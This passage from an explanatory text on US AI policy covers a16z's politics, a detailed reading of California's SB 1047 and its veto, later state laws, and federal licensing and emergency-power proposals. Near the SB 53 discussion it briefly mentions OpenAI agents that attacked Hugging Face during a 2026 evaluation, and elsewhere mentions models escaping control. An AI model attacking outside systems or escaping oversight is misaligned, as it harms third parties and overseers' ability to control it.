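Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz built their political program on the contrast between large companies and startups. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and described incumbents that "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by asking for regulation that newcomers cannot meet. Andreessen and Horowitz promised that, regardless of party, they would support politicians who backed startups, oppose those who opposed startups, and work in good faith with those in between.

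Only one of the partners' complaints, a brief one, concerned AI. They said agencies were getting approval to treat it as brutally as they had treated blockchain companies. They also objected to pressure on banks to drop certain startups, to large companies being blocked from making acquisitions, and to a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, which they said would "absolutely kill" startups and the venture capital industry.

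Some of these complaints make more sense coming from an investor than from a startup. Venture capitalists make much of their money by selling startups to larger companies, so a16z objected when regulators blocked large companies from buying their challengers. A critic at Tech Policy Press found it funny that a manifesto about the threat from incumbents made this objection.

The firm had also invested heavily in AI. Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* lists Character.AI, Hippocratic AI, Ambient.AI and Coactive among the firm's investments, and in late 2023 it led a funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Less than two weeks after the agenda appeared, the firm's founders endorsed Trump. Horowitz said that the future of the firm's business, of new technology and of America was "literally at stake", according to Fortune's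 *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024).

Four months later, in November 2024, the a16z founders softened the contrast between big and little companies in a joint statement with Microsoft's chief executive and president. *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) said it would be shortsighted to ignore the power of collaboration between innovators "big and small". Microsoft was then OpenAI's largest backer and one of the most valuable companies in the world.

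Both sides of the debate later funded political groups. In August 2025, a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favor light regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

Yandle's model fits the accelerationists as well as it fits their opponents. Jezos and his followers sincerely believed that faster technology was a moral duty, and investors who agreed stood to profit from it. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* called both effective altruism and effective accelerationism a thin philosophical cover for the industry's usual impulses. Andreessen had praised technology in writing for years, and nothing suggests that he doubted what he wrote. But anyone who discounts Altman's warnings because of a financial interest should discount a16z's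 reassurances for the same reason.

### Vance's speech in Paris

Clark's *The 'Little Tech Agenda' Becomes a Manifesto for Trump 2.0* calls the agenda, a blog post, the defining moment of the 2024 election, ahead of the attempt on Trump's life. That overstates the post's influence, but its ideas did reach the White House.

On February 11, 2025, Vance, by then vice president, addressed an international AI summit in Paris, part of a series that had begun in Britain in 2023 as a summit on AI safety. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead, and that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and told European governments to stop tightening their rules on American companies. He promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of authoritarian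 censorship.

At the Paris AI summit, Vice President JD Vance repeated an argument he had made in the Senate. He said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulations, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. An investor's case against oversight had become the policy of the United States, and its delegation left without signing the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI.

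## California's SB 1047 and what it would have required

Many of the accelerationists' warnings in 2024 were about California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, and legislators amended it ten times before passing it at the end of August. Some of the best-known claims about the bill describe earlier versions. This section describes the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), except where it mentions an earlier version.

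### Which models the bill covered

The bill would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Salaries and earlier research would not have counted toward the cost.

The bill also covered some fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

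From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the two operation counts every year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. Only the legislature could therefore have extended the rules to new models that cost less than $100 million to train, however far the agency lowered the operation count for new models.

### What counted as a critical harm

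The bill concerned "critical harms", which fell into four groups:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
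- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill never defined "mass casualties", and the last group gave courts some room to extend the list. But ordinary complaints about chatbots, such as bias, false statements or offensive jokes, fell far outside the list.

The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. If a chatbot had repeated a poison recipe from a public library book, its developer would not have been responsible. This is close to the "marginal risk" standard that Martin Casado of a16z wanted regulators to use, although he opposed the bill.

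### What developers had to do

SB 1047 would have required a developer to do most of the work before training a model. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms, what it would do about them and when it would order a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could ask for the full one.

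Before releasing the model or using it for anything other than training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would also have had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model.

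SB 1047 would have let a developer release a model without an official's approval. Within 30 days after the model first went into use, and every year after that, the developer would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of a critical harm.

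The bill would have let employees take concerns to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, and barred companies from using employment contracts to stop them. This protection extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. Employees of covered developers could also have reported dangerous models that were too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Developers would have had to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who used it monthly updates.

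The bill would also have required cloud companies to vet any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The company would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

The last part of the bill called for a 14-member group to plan CalCompute, a subsidized public computing cluster for researchers and startups, preferably at the University of California. This part would have taken effect only if the legislature later funded it.

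### Four developers

Suppose four companies ask their lawyers what they owe under the bill.

The first developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $150 million, so it meets both conditions and owes all the developer's duties. If a violation causes injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to 10% of the training cost, or $15 million. For a later violation, the maximum rises to 30%, or $45 million. These penalties are small next to a $500 million disaster, but the state can also sue for damages, which have no cap.

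The second company spends $60 million on training. It owes nothing as a developer, however many operations it gets for the money.

The third is a startup that spends $3 million fine-tuning the first company's model. It has no duties under the bill either, but it is less clear whether the first company has duties regarding the startup's version. Many of a developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", and the drafters presumably meant these to include cheaply modified copies, because cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Yet the clause on fine-tuned copies covered only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the startup's version is neither a covered model nor a derivative of one.

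This looks like a drafting mistake that might not have mattered much. The bill required courts to interpret it liberally, and the first company would still have had to test how later modifications could make its model dangerous. A victim's lawyer could also have argued that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm.

The fourth company, also a startup, spends $12 million on fine-tuning. That exceeds the dollar threshold, but the startup becomes a developer only if it also uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations. At the price the first company paid, $75 million for 10^26 operations, $12 million buys only 1.6 × 10^25. The startup therefore has no duties as a developer, and its version is a derivative that the first company must take into account. If computing power cost about half as much, $12 million would buy enough operations, and the startup would have all of a developer's duties,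 including the protocol and the annual audit.

The second and third companies would have no duties under the bill whether or not they published their weights, but publishing would matter a great deal for the first company. It would not have to recall copies from other people's computers, because the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. But its duty to take reasonable care extended to derivatives made by anyone else. Since users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, the company would need good reason to think the model was acceptably safe without them. It could not use license terms to pass its liability on to users, because the bill voided such terms. The same would apply to the fourth company if it crossed both thresholds.

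### What changed in August

On August 15 the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with amendments that addressed many of the industry's complaints. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, had described a new state entity to oversee the development of powerful models. The amendments removed this entity, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its remaining work to the existing Government Operations Agency. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the agency's regulations. One seat was for the open-source community and another for the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

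The amendments made three other important changes:

- Developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.
- They had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, where earlier versions had demanded "reasonable assurance".
- The attorney general could seek the large civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, the standard courts already use in negligence cases. Critics still thought the bill required developers to be confident that nobody could misuse a model catastrophically. Supporters answered that it had never required certainty. The final text supports them, because courts would have had to consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer followed it and how it compared with those of similar companies. A careful developer could therefore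 have complied with the law even if a catastrophe occurred.

The third change reduced the state's power to punish bad practice before anything went wrong, but the attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply.

### Jail for founders

Opponents, including Y Combinator, warned that the bill's perjury clause could send developers to jail for failing to foresee how someone might misuse their models. Perjury is a felony in California, but it requires knowingly making a false statement. An executive who honestly misjudged a risk would not have committed it, even under the earlier versions of the bill.

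The claim was an exaggeration in June, and it was wrong by the end of August because the final bill contains no criminal penalties. Its enforcement section allows only civil actions, with fines, damages and court orders.

### The "kill switch"

Under the shutdown requirement, a developer would have needed to be able to stop training its model and turn off every copy it controlled, so people who called it a "kill switch" were partly right. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) correctly reported that the requirement covered only models that companies "directly control". Wiener had narrowed it after open-source developers objected that they could not recall a published model.

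SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies to be able to shut down models that belonged to their customers. A startup that rented its computers could therefore have lost access to them if its supplier used that capability.

Under the bill, the developer would have decided in its protocol when to order a shutdown, and would have had to consider whether this would disrupt critical infrastructure. No official could have ordered a shutdown on their own authority, and the attorney general would have needed a court order to force one.

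### The end of open models

No open-weight model available in the summer of 2024 appears to have met SB 1047's threshold. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, less than half the number required. The bill would not have stopped anyone from using, modifying or sharing that model. Yann LeCun of Meta suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI, and many developers feared that Meta would stop publishing its Llama models.

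The fear that the bill would discourage open release was more reasonable for the next generation of models. A company that published a covered model would have remained exposed to liability for what others did with it, and could not have monitored them. A cautious legal department might have advised against publication even if the chance of a critical harm was small. Lawrence Lessig, who co-founded Creative Commons and supported the bill, thought instead that safety requirements would make open models more popular, because developers who built on them would face less risk of harm and of liability for it.

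Neither side could show what Meta would do. The bill's text supports a narrower version of LeCun's claim, that the law would have discouraged companies from publishing the most expensive models, especially those that were dangerous without their safeguards. Safety advocates considered this part of the bill's purpose.

### A "light-touch" bill

Wiener described SB 1047 as a light-touch bill. According to ASIS's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, he also called it a "commonsense measure" that put large companies' existing commitments into law. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

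This is a fair description of the paperwork, but it understates the bill's other requirements. A company could publish a policy, follow it and still break the law if the policy was unreasonably weak. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk was also a real restriction, even though the developer made the first judgment about its own model. The bill also required annual outside audits and allowed penalties of tens of millions of dollars, neither of which companies had promised the White House.

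SB 1047 was "light-touch" for nearly every company in California because it did not apply to them. For the few developers it covered, it would have been the most demanding AI safety law in the country, though much less demanding than a licensing requirement.

### Who supported it and how legislators voted

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode Justice and Economic Security California, a group that campaigns on economic inequality. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to the governor in favor, and more than 120 Hollywood figures signed a statement of support. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a separate letter supporting the bill. Some were contradicting their employers, since Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents.

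The California Chamber of Commerce, several technology trade associations and some researchers at the University of California and Caltech opposed the bill. The most damaging political opposition came from Wiener's own party. Nine California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren.

Published counts of the Assembly vote differ. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives 41–9. The legislature's record, reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives 48–16, with 15 members not voting. The lower count is probably an early tally, because Assembly members may add their votes later the same day.

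| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Senate, first passage | 32 | 1 |
| August 28 | Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine over the summer, although the bill had become weaker. The most likely reason is the industry's campaign, which had barely started in May. At least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for the bill in the Assembly.

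Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill had enough support in the Senate but was six votes short in the Assembly. The legislature did not override the veto by the November 30 deadline.

### What the polls measured

Both sides commissioned polls, and each got the answer it wanted.

| Who paid for the poll | Who was asked | Result |
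|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation | Californians, three times | About 59% in support in July, 65% in early August and 70% in late August |
| Center for AI Safety, a sponsor | Californians | 77% in support of required safety tests |
| Economic Security Project, linked to a sponsor | Registered voters nationwide | 78% in support |
| California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent | Californians | 28% in support, 46% opposed |

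The wording explains much of the difference. The two polls connected to sponsors used almost the same words to describe almost the same requirement, that companies test the most powerful systems. Both gave biological weapons and a shutdown of the power grid as examples of what the tests might reveal. Neither mentioned costs or open-weight models, and few people oppose testing for biological weapons when they hear no argument against it.

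The Chamber said the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". It also said that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for failing to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. Under the final text, a startup could face such a fine only if it had spent enough on computing power to count as a developer and then broken the law in a way that caused harm or an imminent threat. The bill would have applied to any company doing business in California, so moving out of the state would have done little to avoid it.

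The sponsors' questions were one-sided, but they described the bill's main requirement accurately. The Chamber's question was one-sided and misleading. The AI Policy Institute's wording was the closest to neutral of the four. It mentioned testing and described liability as applying only to companies that had failed to take appropriate precautions.

So the polls are decent evidence that Californians liked the idea of compulsory safety tests, but weak evidence of what they thought of SB 1047 in particular, because most respondents probably knew only what the interviewer had just told them.

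### Newsom's veto

Newsom had hinted at a veto earlier in September, when he told a technology conference that the bill would have a "chilling effect on the industry", as TheWrap reported. In his official explanation, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) puts less emphasis on innovation and mostly argues that the bill regulated the wrong things.

Newsom objected first to regulating models by size. Smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill did have this gap, since it had no equivalent to the threshold in Biden's executive order for models trained mainly on biological data, which was a thousand times lower than the order's general one. DeepSeek's cheaply trained V3, released three months after the veto, would also have fallen outside the bill.

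Newsom's objection that the bill left out dangerous small models was an argument for a broader law than the one he vetoed. Supporters had chosen the $100 million threshold to spare startups and universities. Covering small models would have meant regulating many more companies, including those whose innovation he said he was protecting. Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

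Newsom's second objection was that the bill ignored how people use a model. He said it did not account for whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Regulating by use makes sense for a harm like discrimination, which depends on whether an employer uses the model to screen job applicants or to check spelling, but it works badly for weapons. A general chatbot that can help someone culture a pathogen is dangerous even if nearly all its customers use it to write emails, and its developer cannot know in advance which customer will ask for that help.

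He also said he would not settle for a law without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He named the US AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks, as an example of the right approach. SB 1047 already required developers to consider the institute's guidance and California's audit rules to be consistent with it. Newsom agreed with Wiener in the same message that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he never explained how much evidence would be enough.

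Newsom's argument about adaptability is stronger. He wrote that rules must keep pace with a technology "still in its infancy". The bill tried to do this with annual reviews of the operation counts and a flexible standard of care. But it fixed the dollar amounts, so the agency could not have responded if dangerous models became cheap to train.

Several of the bill's opponents had said that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Newsom disagreed, and thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. Wiener replied, as quoted in thevergetoday's *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*, that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" while Congress was paralyzed. That slightly overstated the case, because the reporting duties in Biden's order were still in force, though they lasted less than four more months.

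### The laws that followed

When he announced the veto, Newsom said he would work on new safeguards with a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group's report in June 2025 recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener put much of this into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

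New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. The legislature had passed a stronger version in June, which banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended |
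|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Similar to SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
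| New whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes | No |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's disclosure requirements but dropped most of its requirements to take safety measures. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. But the law sets no standard of care for the framework, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. The fines are also much smaller. A developer that spent $150 million on computing power to train a model would have risked a $15 million fine for a first serious violation of SB 1047, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

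SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 in one respect. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. SB 1047 required an assessment before a company used a model internally, but exempted training and evaluation. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were undergoing an evaluation, so the exemption might well have applied to them. OpenAI would still have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the agents down, because those duties began before training.

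Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is hard to reconcile with his main reason for vetoing SB 1047. The new law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models, regardless of whether they operate in high-risk settings, and it doesn't cover small specialized models. It omits SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and liability for unreasonable risk. Newsom had not specifically objected to any of these provisions in his veto message, but the companies that lobbied against SB 1047 had.

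## How much power each proposal gave the government

The table ranks nine kinds of AI rule from the least government power to the most, based on what each rule lets officials forbid, what evidence they need, and when a company can go to court. In 2024, critics of AI rules spoke of state control and supporters spoke of a light touch, but neither phrase identifies what an official could do to a company.

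| Rule | What officials can forbid | Evidence they need | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing | Whatever the company agrees to share | None, because the company can walk away |
| Reporting | Failing to report, or lying | A missing or false report | The company can contest a fine |
| Published safety plans | Breaking the plan | A gap between the plan and the company's conduct | The company can contest a fine |
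| Liability | Nothing in advance | Proof of harm, and usually of carelessness | A court decides the whole case |
| Compulsory audits | Operating without an auditor | A missing or inadequate audit | The company can contest a fine or order |
| Licensing | Training or release without permission | None, because the developer must make the case | The company can appeal, but has to wait |
| Limits on computing power | Any training run above the limit | The size of the run | The company can challenge the limit, but not by showing that its model is safe |
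| Emergency shutdown | Further training or use, even of a model already on sale | A finding of imminent danger | Review often comes after the shutdown |
| State ownership or direction | Anything an owner or manager could | None about a particular model | Disputes are mostly about legal authority and compensation |

The biggest increase in government power is from audits to licensing. If officials do nothing, a developer can still release its model under an audit law, but has to wait under a licensing law. A slow or understaffed licensing agency can therefore delay a release without ever denying a license.

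The ranking is rough. An emergency power may go unused for decades, while a licensing agency makes decisions every week. Officials who can refuse a license on only a few grounds may also have less discretion than officials enforcing a vaguely worded duty lower on the list.

Biden's executive order belongs with the reporting rules. SB 1047 would have required safety plans and audits, imposed liability, and banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, though the state would have had to go to court to enforce the ban. Three other proposals from the spring of 2024 would have given the government more power.

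### The Senate framework

On April 16, 2024, the Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King proposed a licensing system for AI models. It would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the senators took from Biden's order. A model would also have had to be general-purpose or intended for work in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or nuclear technology. Reed's office stressed in its press release, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, that no such model existed yet.

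The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) would have required companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware to vet their customers and report large purchases. A developer would have had to notify the government before training a model, build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and protect the model from theft. It would then have needed a license to release the model. Officials could have allowed the safest models to have open weights and restricted riskier ones to vetted customers or limited public use. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, which lists the framework as enacted, although it was only a proposal.

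Under the senators' framework, officials could consider only whether the safeguards against those four threats were sufficient, so a chatbot's political slant would not have been a lawful reason to refuse a license. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about uncontrollable AI, praised the framework in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) but asked the senators to cover loss of control as well as misuse. That would have closed a real gap, but it would also have given officials a ground for refusal that is much harder to test.

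The framework did not mention appeals. The senators suggested four possible licensing bodies: the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, a new agency, or a group of agencies modeled on the committee that reviews foreign investment. The choice could have greatly affected a company's ability to appeal a licensing decision. Companies can normally challenge an agency's final decision in court, but the law on foreign investment bars courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a deal, except to make sure the procedure was fair.

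### The Gladstone report

In November 2022, the State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a four-person firm, to write a report on AI risks, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The firm dated its report February 26, 2024, and released it on March 11. The report has a disclaimer on its first page that its views are not those of the department or the government, though some headlines called it a State Department report.

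*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) proposed increasing government power in stages. For the first one to three years, the executive branch would impose temporary safeguards on developers and control the supply of advanced chips. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to write rules and license both development and deployment. Congress would also establish civil and criminal liability and define emergency powers. Finally, treaties would extend the system abroad, and an International AI Agency would check compliance.

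One proposal measured safety by "breakout" time, the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that matched the best existing one. In its example, the goal was that nobody could train an equivalent of GPT-4 in less than 18 months, even under worst-case assumptions. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek had trained a better model in about two months on roughly 2,000 chips. To meet the 18-month target, officials would therefore have had to control computing clusters that many ordinary companies can afford.

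According to *Time* magazine, which obtained the full report before publication, the report also said that the new agency could cap training compute, perhaps just above the level used for the leading models of the day, and that the government should urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. A cap would give the government more power than licensing, because a developer could not exceed it even by proving that its model was safe.

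Harris and his co-authors said they wanted a wide margin of safety because the risks were severe, uncertain and irreversible. In practice, officials would restrict models without showing that any particular one was dangerous. Harris and his co-authors conceded that excessive regulation might harm innovation and that some of their recommendations might be flawed. Their executive summary does not discuss appeals.

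### The Center for AI Policy's permits

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, turned part of the Gladstone plan into model legislation, a draft law written in the hope that a member of Congress will introduce it. Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) links the draft to the stage of the plan that would create a licensing agency, and the two proposals gave the agency almost the same name. The page is dated March 11, the day the Gladstone report came out. The formal announcement, Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), followed on April 9.

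The blogger thezvi reviewed the bill section by section in *RTFB*. The bill sorted AI systems by level of concern. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order, would have to register their plans and test the systems every month. If a system scored 80% on any one of certain tests, its developer would have to stop training and apply for permits.

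A developer of a "high-concern" system would need four permits: for the hardware, for training, for possessing the weights and for deploying the model. A substantial change would require a new application. Developers of specialized tools, such as those for weather forecasting, would have a form of less than two pages, and existing systems would be exempt.

Officials would score each permit application, partly on the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. thezvi supported most of the bill's aims but worried that an agency could use this criterion to favor insiders or to deny Elon Musk a permit. He also thought a powerful open-weight model would have little chance of approval because its developer could not monitor it or shut it down, although the bill directed officials to weigh the benefits of openness.

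Under the bill, three randomly chosen judges within the agency would decide on an application within 60 days. A rejected company could appeal to a board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the ordinary courts. thezvi thought this gave companies too many chances, since the bill was meant to prevent a single catastrophic mistake. His complaint suggests that the drafters chose to limit the agency's power.

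The emergency powers were far broader. In an AI-related national security emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier AI altogether for up to a year, or longer with Congress's approval. Anyone who knowingly defied an emergency order could go to prison for 10 to 25 years.

Neil Chilson, a critic of the bill, wrote in the libertarian magazine *Reason* that the emergency powers could last six months. Jason Green-Lowe (2024), who directed the center and presumably knew the text well, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Even with that correction, an unelected administrator would have had emergency powers for two months.

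Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it required government permission before speech. thezvi dismissed this as crying wolf. American courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases and have upheld many licensing laws for dangerous products, but no court has ruled on a permit system for AI models. Whether or not the bill was constitutional, critics like Duffield and Chilson were right that it proposed state control over frontier AI.

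### Bostrom's vulnerable world

No 2024 proposal described here called for surveillance of ordinary people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed such surveillance in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which critics often cite as evidence that concern about catastrophe leads to support for it.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or gray (mixed ones). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, if physicists had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a few people among billions would have wanted to use one, and cities could not have survived.

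In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom argues that the world is exposed to a discovery that could devastate civilization because states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless these conditions change enough.

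Bostrom considers slowing dangerous research and reducing the number of people with destructive motives, but doubts that either would be enough. He sees extremely effective policing and effective global governance as more general remedies. To show what such policing could involve, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar-like device with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI monitors the recordings and alerts human officers.

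Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. He treats the possibility of a black ball as a reason for stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed against their dangers. He warns that surveillance could help a despot and that a world government could make bad rule permanent. He does not recommend building the panopticon, but he discusses developing it without switching it on, and warns that even this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky.

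Adam Thierer, an advocate of permissionless innovation, argued in a 2023 paper for the free-market R Street Institute that this kind of reasoning leads to global control. He reasoned that if any unsupervised laboratory could cause the catastrophe, no country can stay outside the system, and somebody needs the power to watch and punish everyone. He believed such an authority would itself threaten humanity.

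Thierer's criticism applies well to a technology that anyone can build at home, but less well to the frontier models of 2024, which only a few companies could train. But a government that wanted to prevent anyone from having a given capability, as the Gladstone report suggested, would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers as training got cheaper. Audit and liability laws do not create this pressure to expand monitoring, because they can improve the conduct of the largest companies without stopping everyone else.

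### Advocates who feared concentrated power

Safety advocates also worried about the misuse of power over AI. In a 2023 article for the *Journal of Democracy*, Yoshua Bengio proposed that several countries jointly supervise a network of non-profit laboratories for defensive AI research, partly so that no single government or company could use the technology to dominate others. Vitalik Buterin proposed a chip shutdown that would apply to all chips or none, to guard against favoritism.

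thezvi disliked emergency powers too, and cited the danger that a government would create an emergency to escape the law. He accepted them because he thought a president would try to stop a truly dangerous system anyway, and preferred written limits to improvised ones. This is a good argument for having an emergency law, though not for one as broad as the Center for AI Policy's.

Some advocates worried instead that officials would be too constrained. Jules Robins, who read the bill at thezvi's request, complained that some of its checks on officials might stop the more cautious ones from acting. Such checks apply to careful and reckless administrators alike, and lawmakers cannot know which kind they will get.

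### Two federal bills in 2026

By 2026 Congress was considering much more specific powers. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Democrat Lori Trahan. That October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The two bills have similar thresholds for blocking a model but give the decision to different people.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
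|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if the Department of Commerce asks |
| Danger required | An imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control |
| When a court decides | After a final order, except on constitutional claims | Before any order |
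| Deference to the government | Considerable | None |
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal license | Register and certify themselves |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, and in urgent cases could do so without warning the company. The company would then have ten days to request a hearing. An officer chosen by the secretary could conduct the hearing, and the secretary would have to show "adequate evidence". No court could consider that evidence until the secretary issued a final order, so a suspension could last up to 45 days before a judge reviewed the facts.

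A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it repeatedly by making a new finding each time. A federal court in Washington could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The act would also limit the government. Federal officials, including the president, could legally restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act. The secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of any order. Information that people can already get elsewhere would not count toward the risk.

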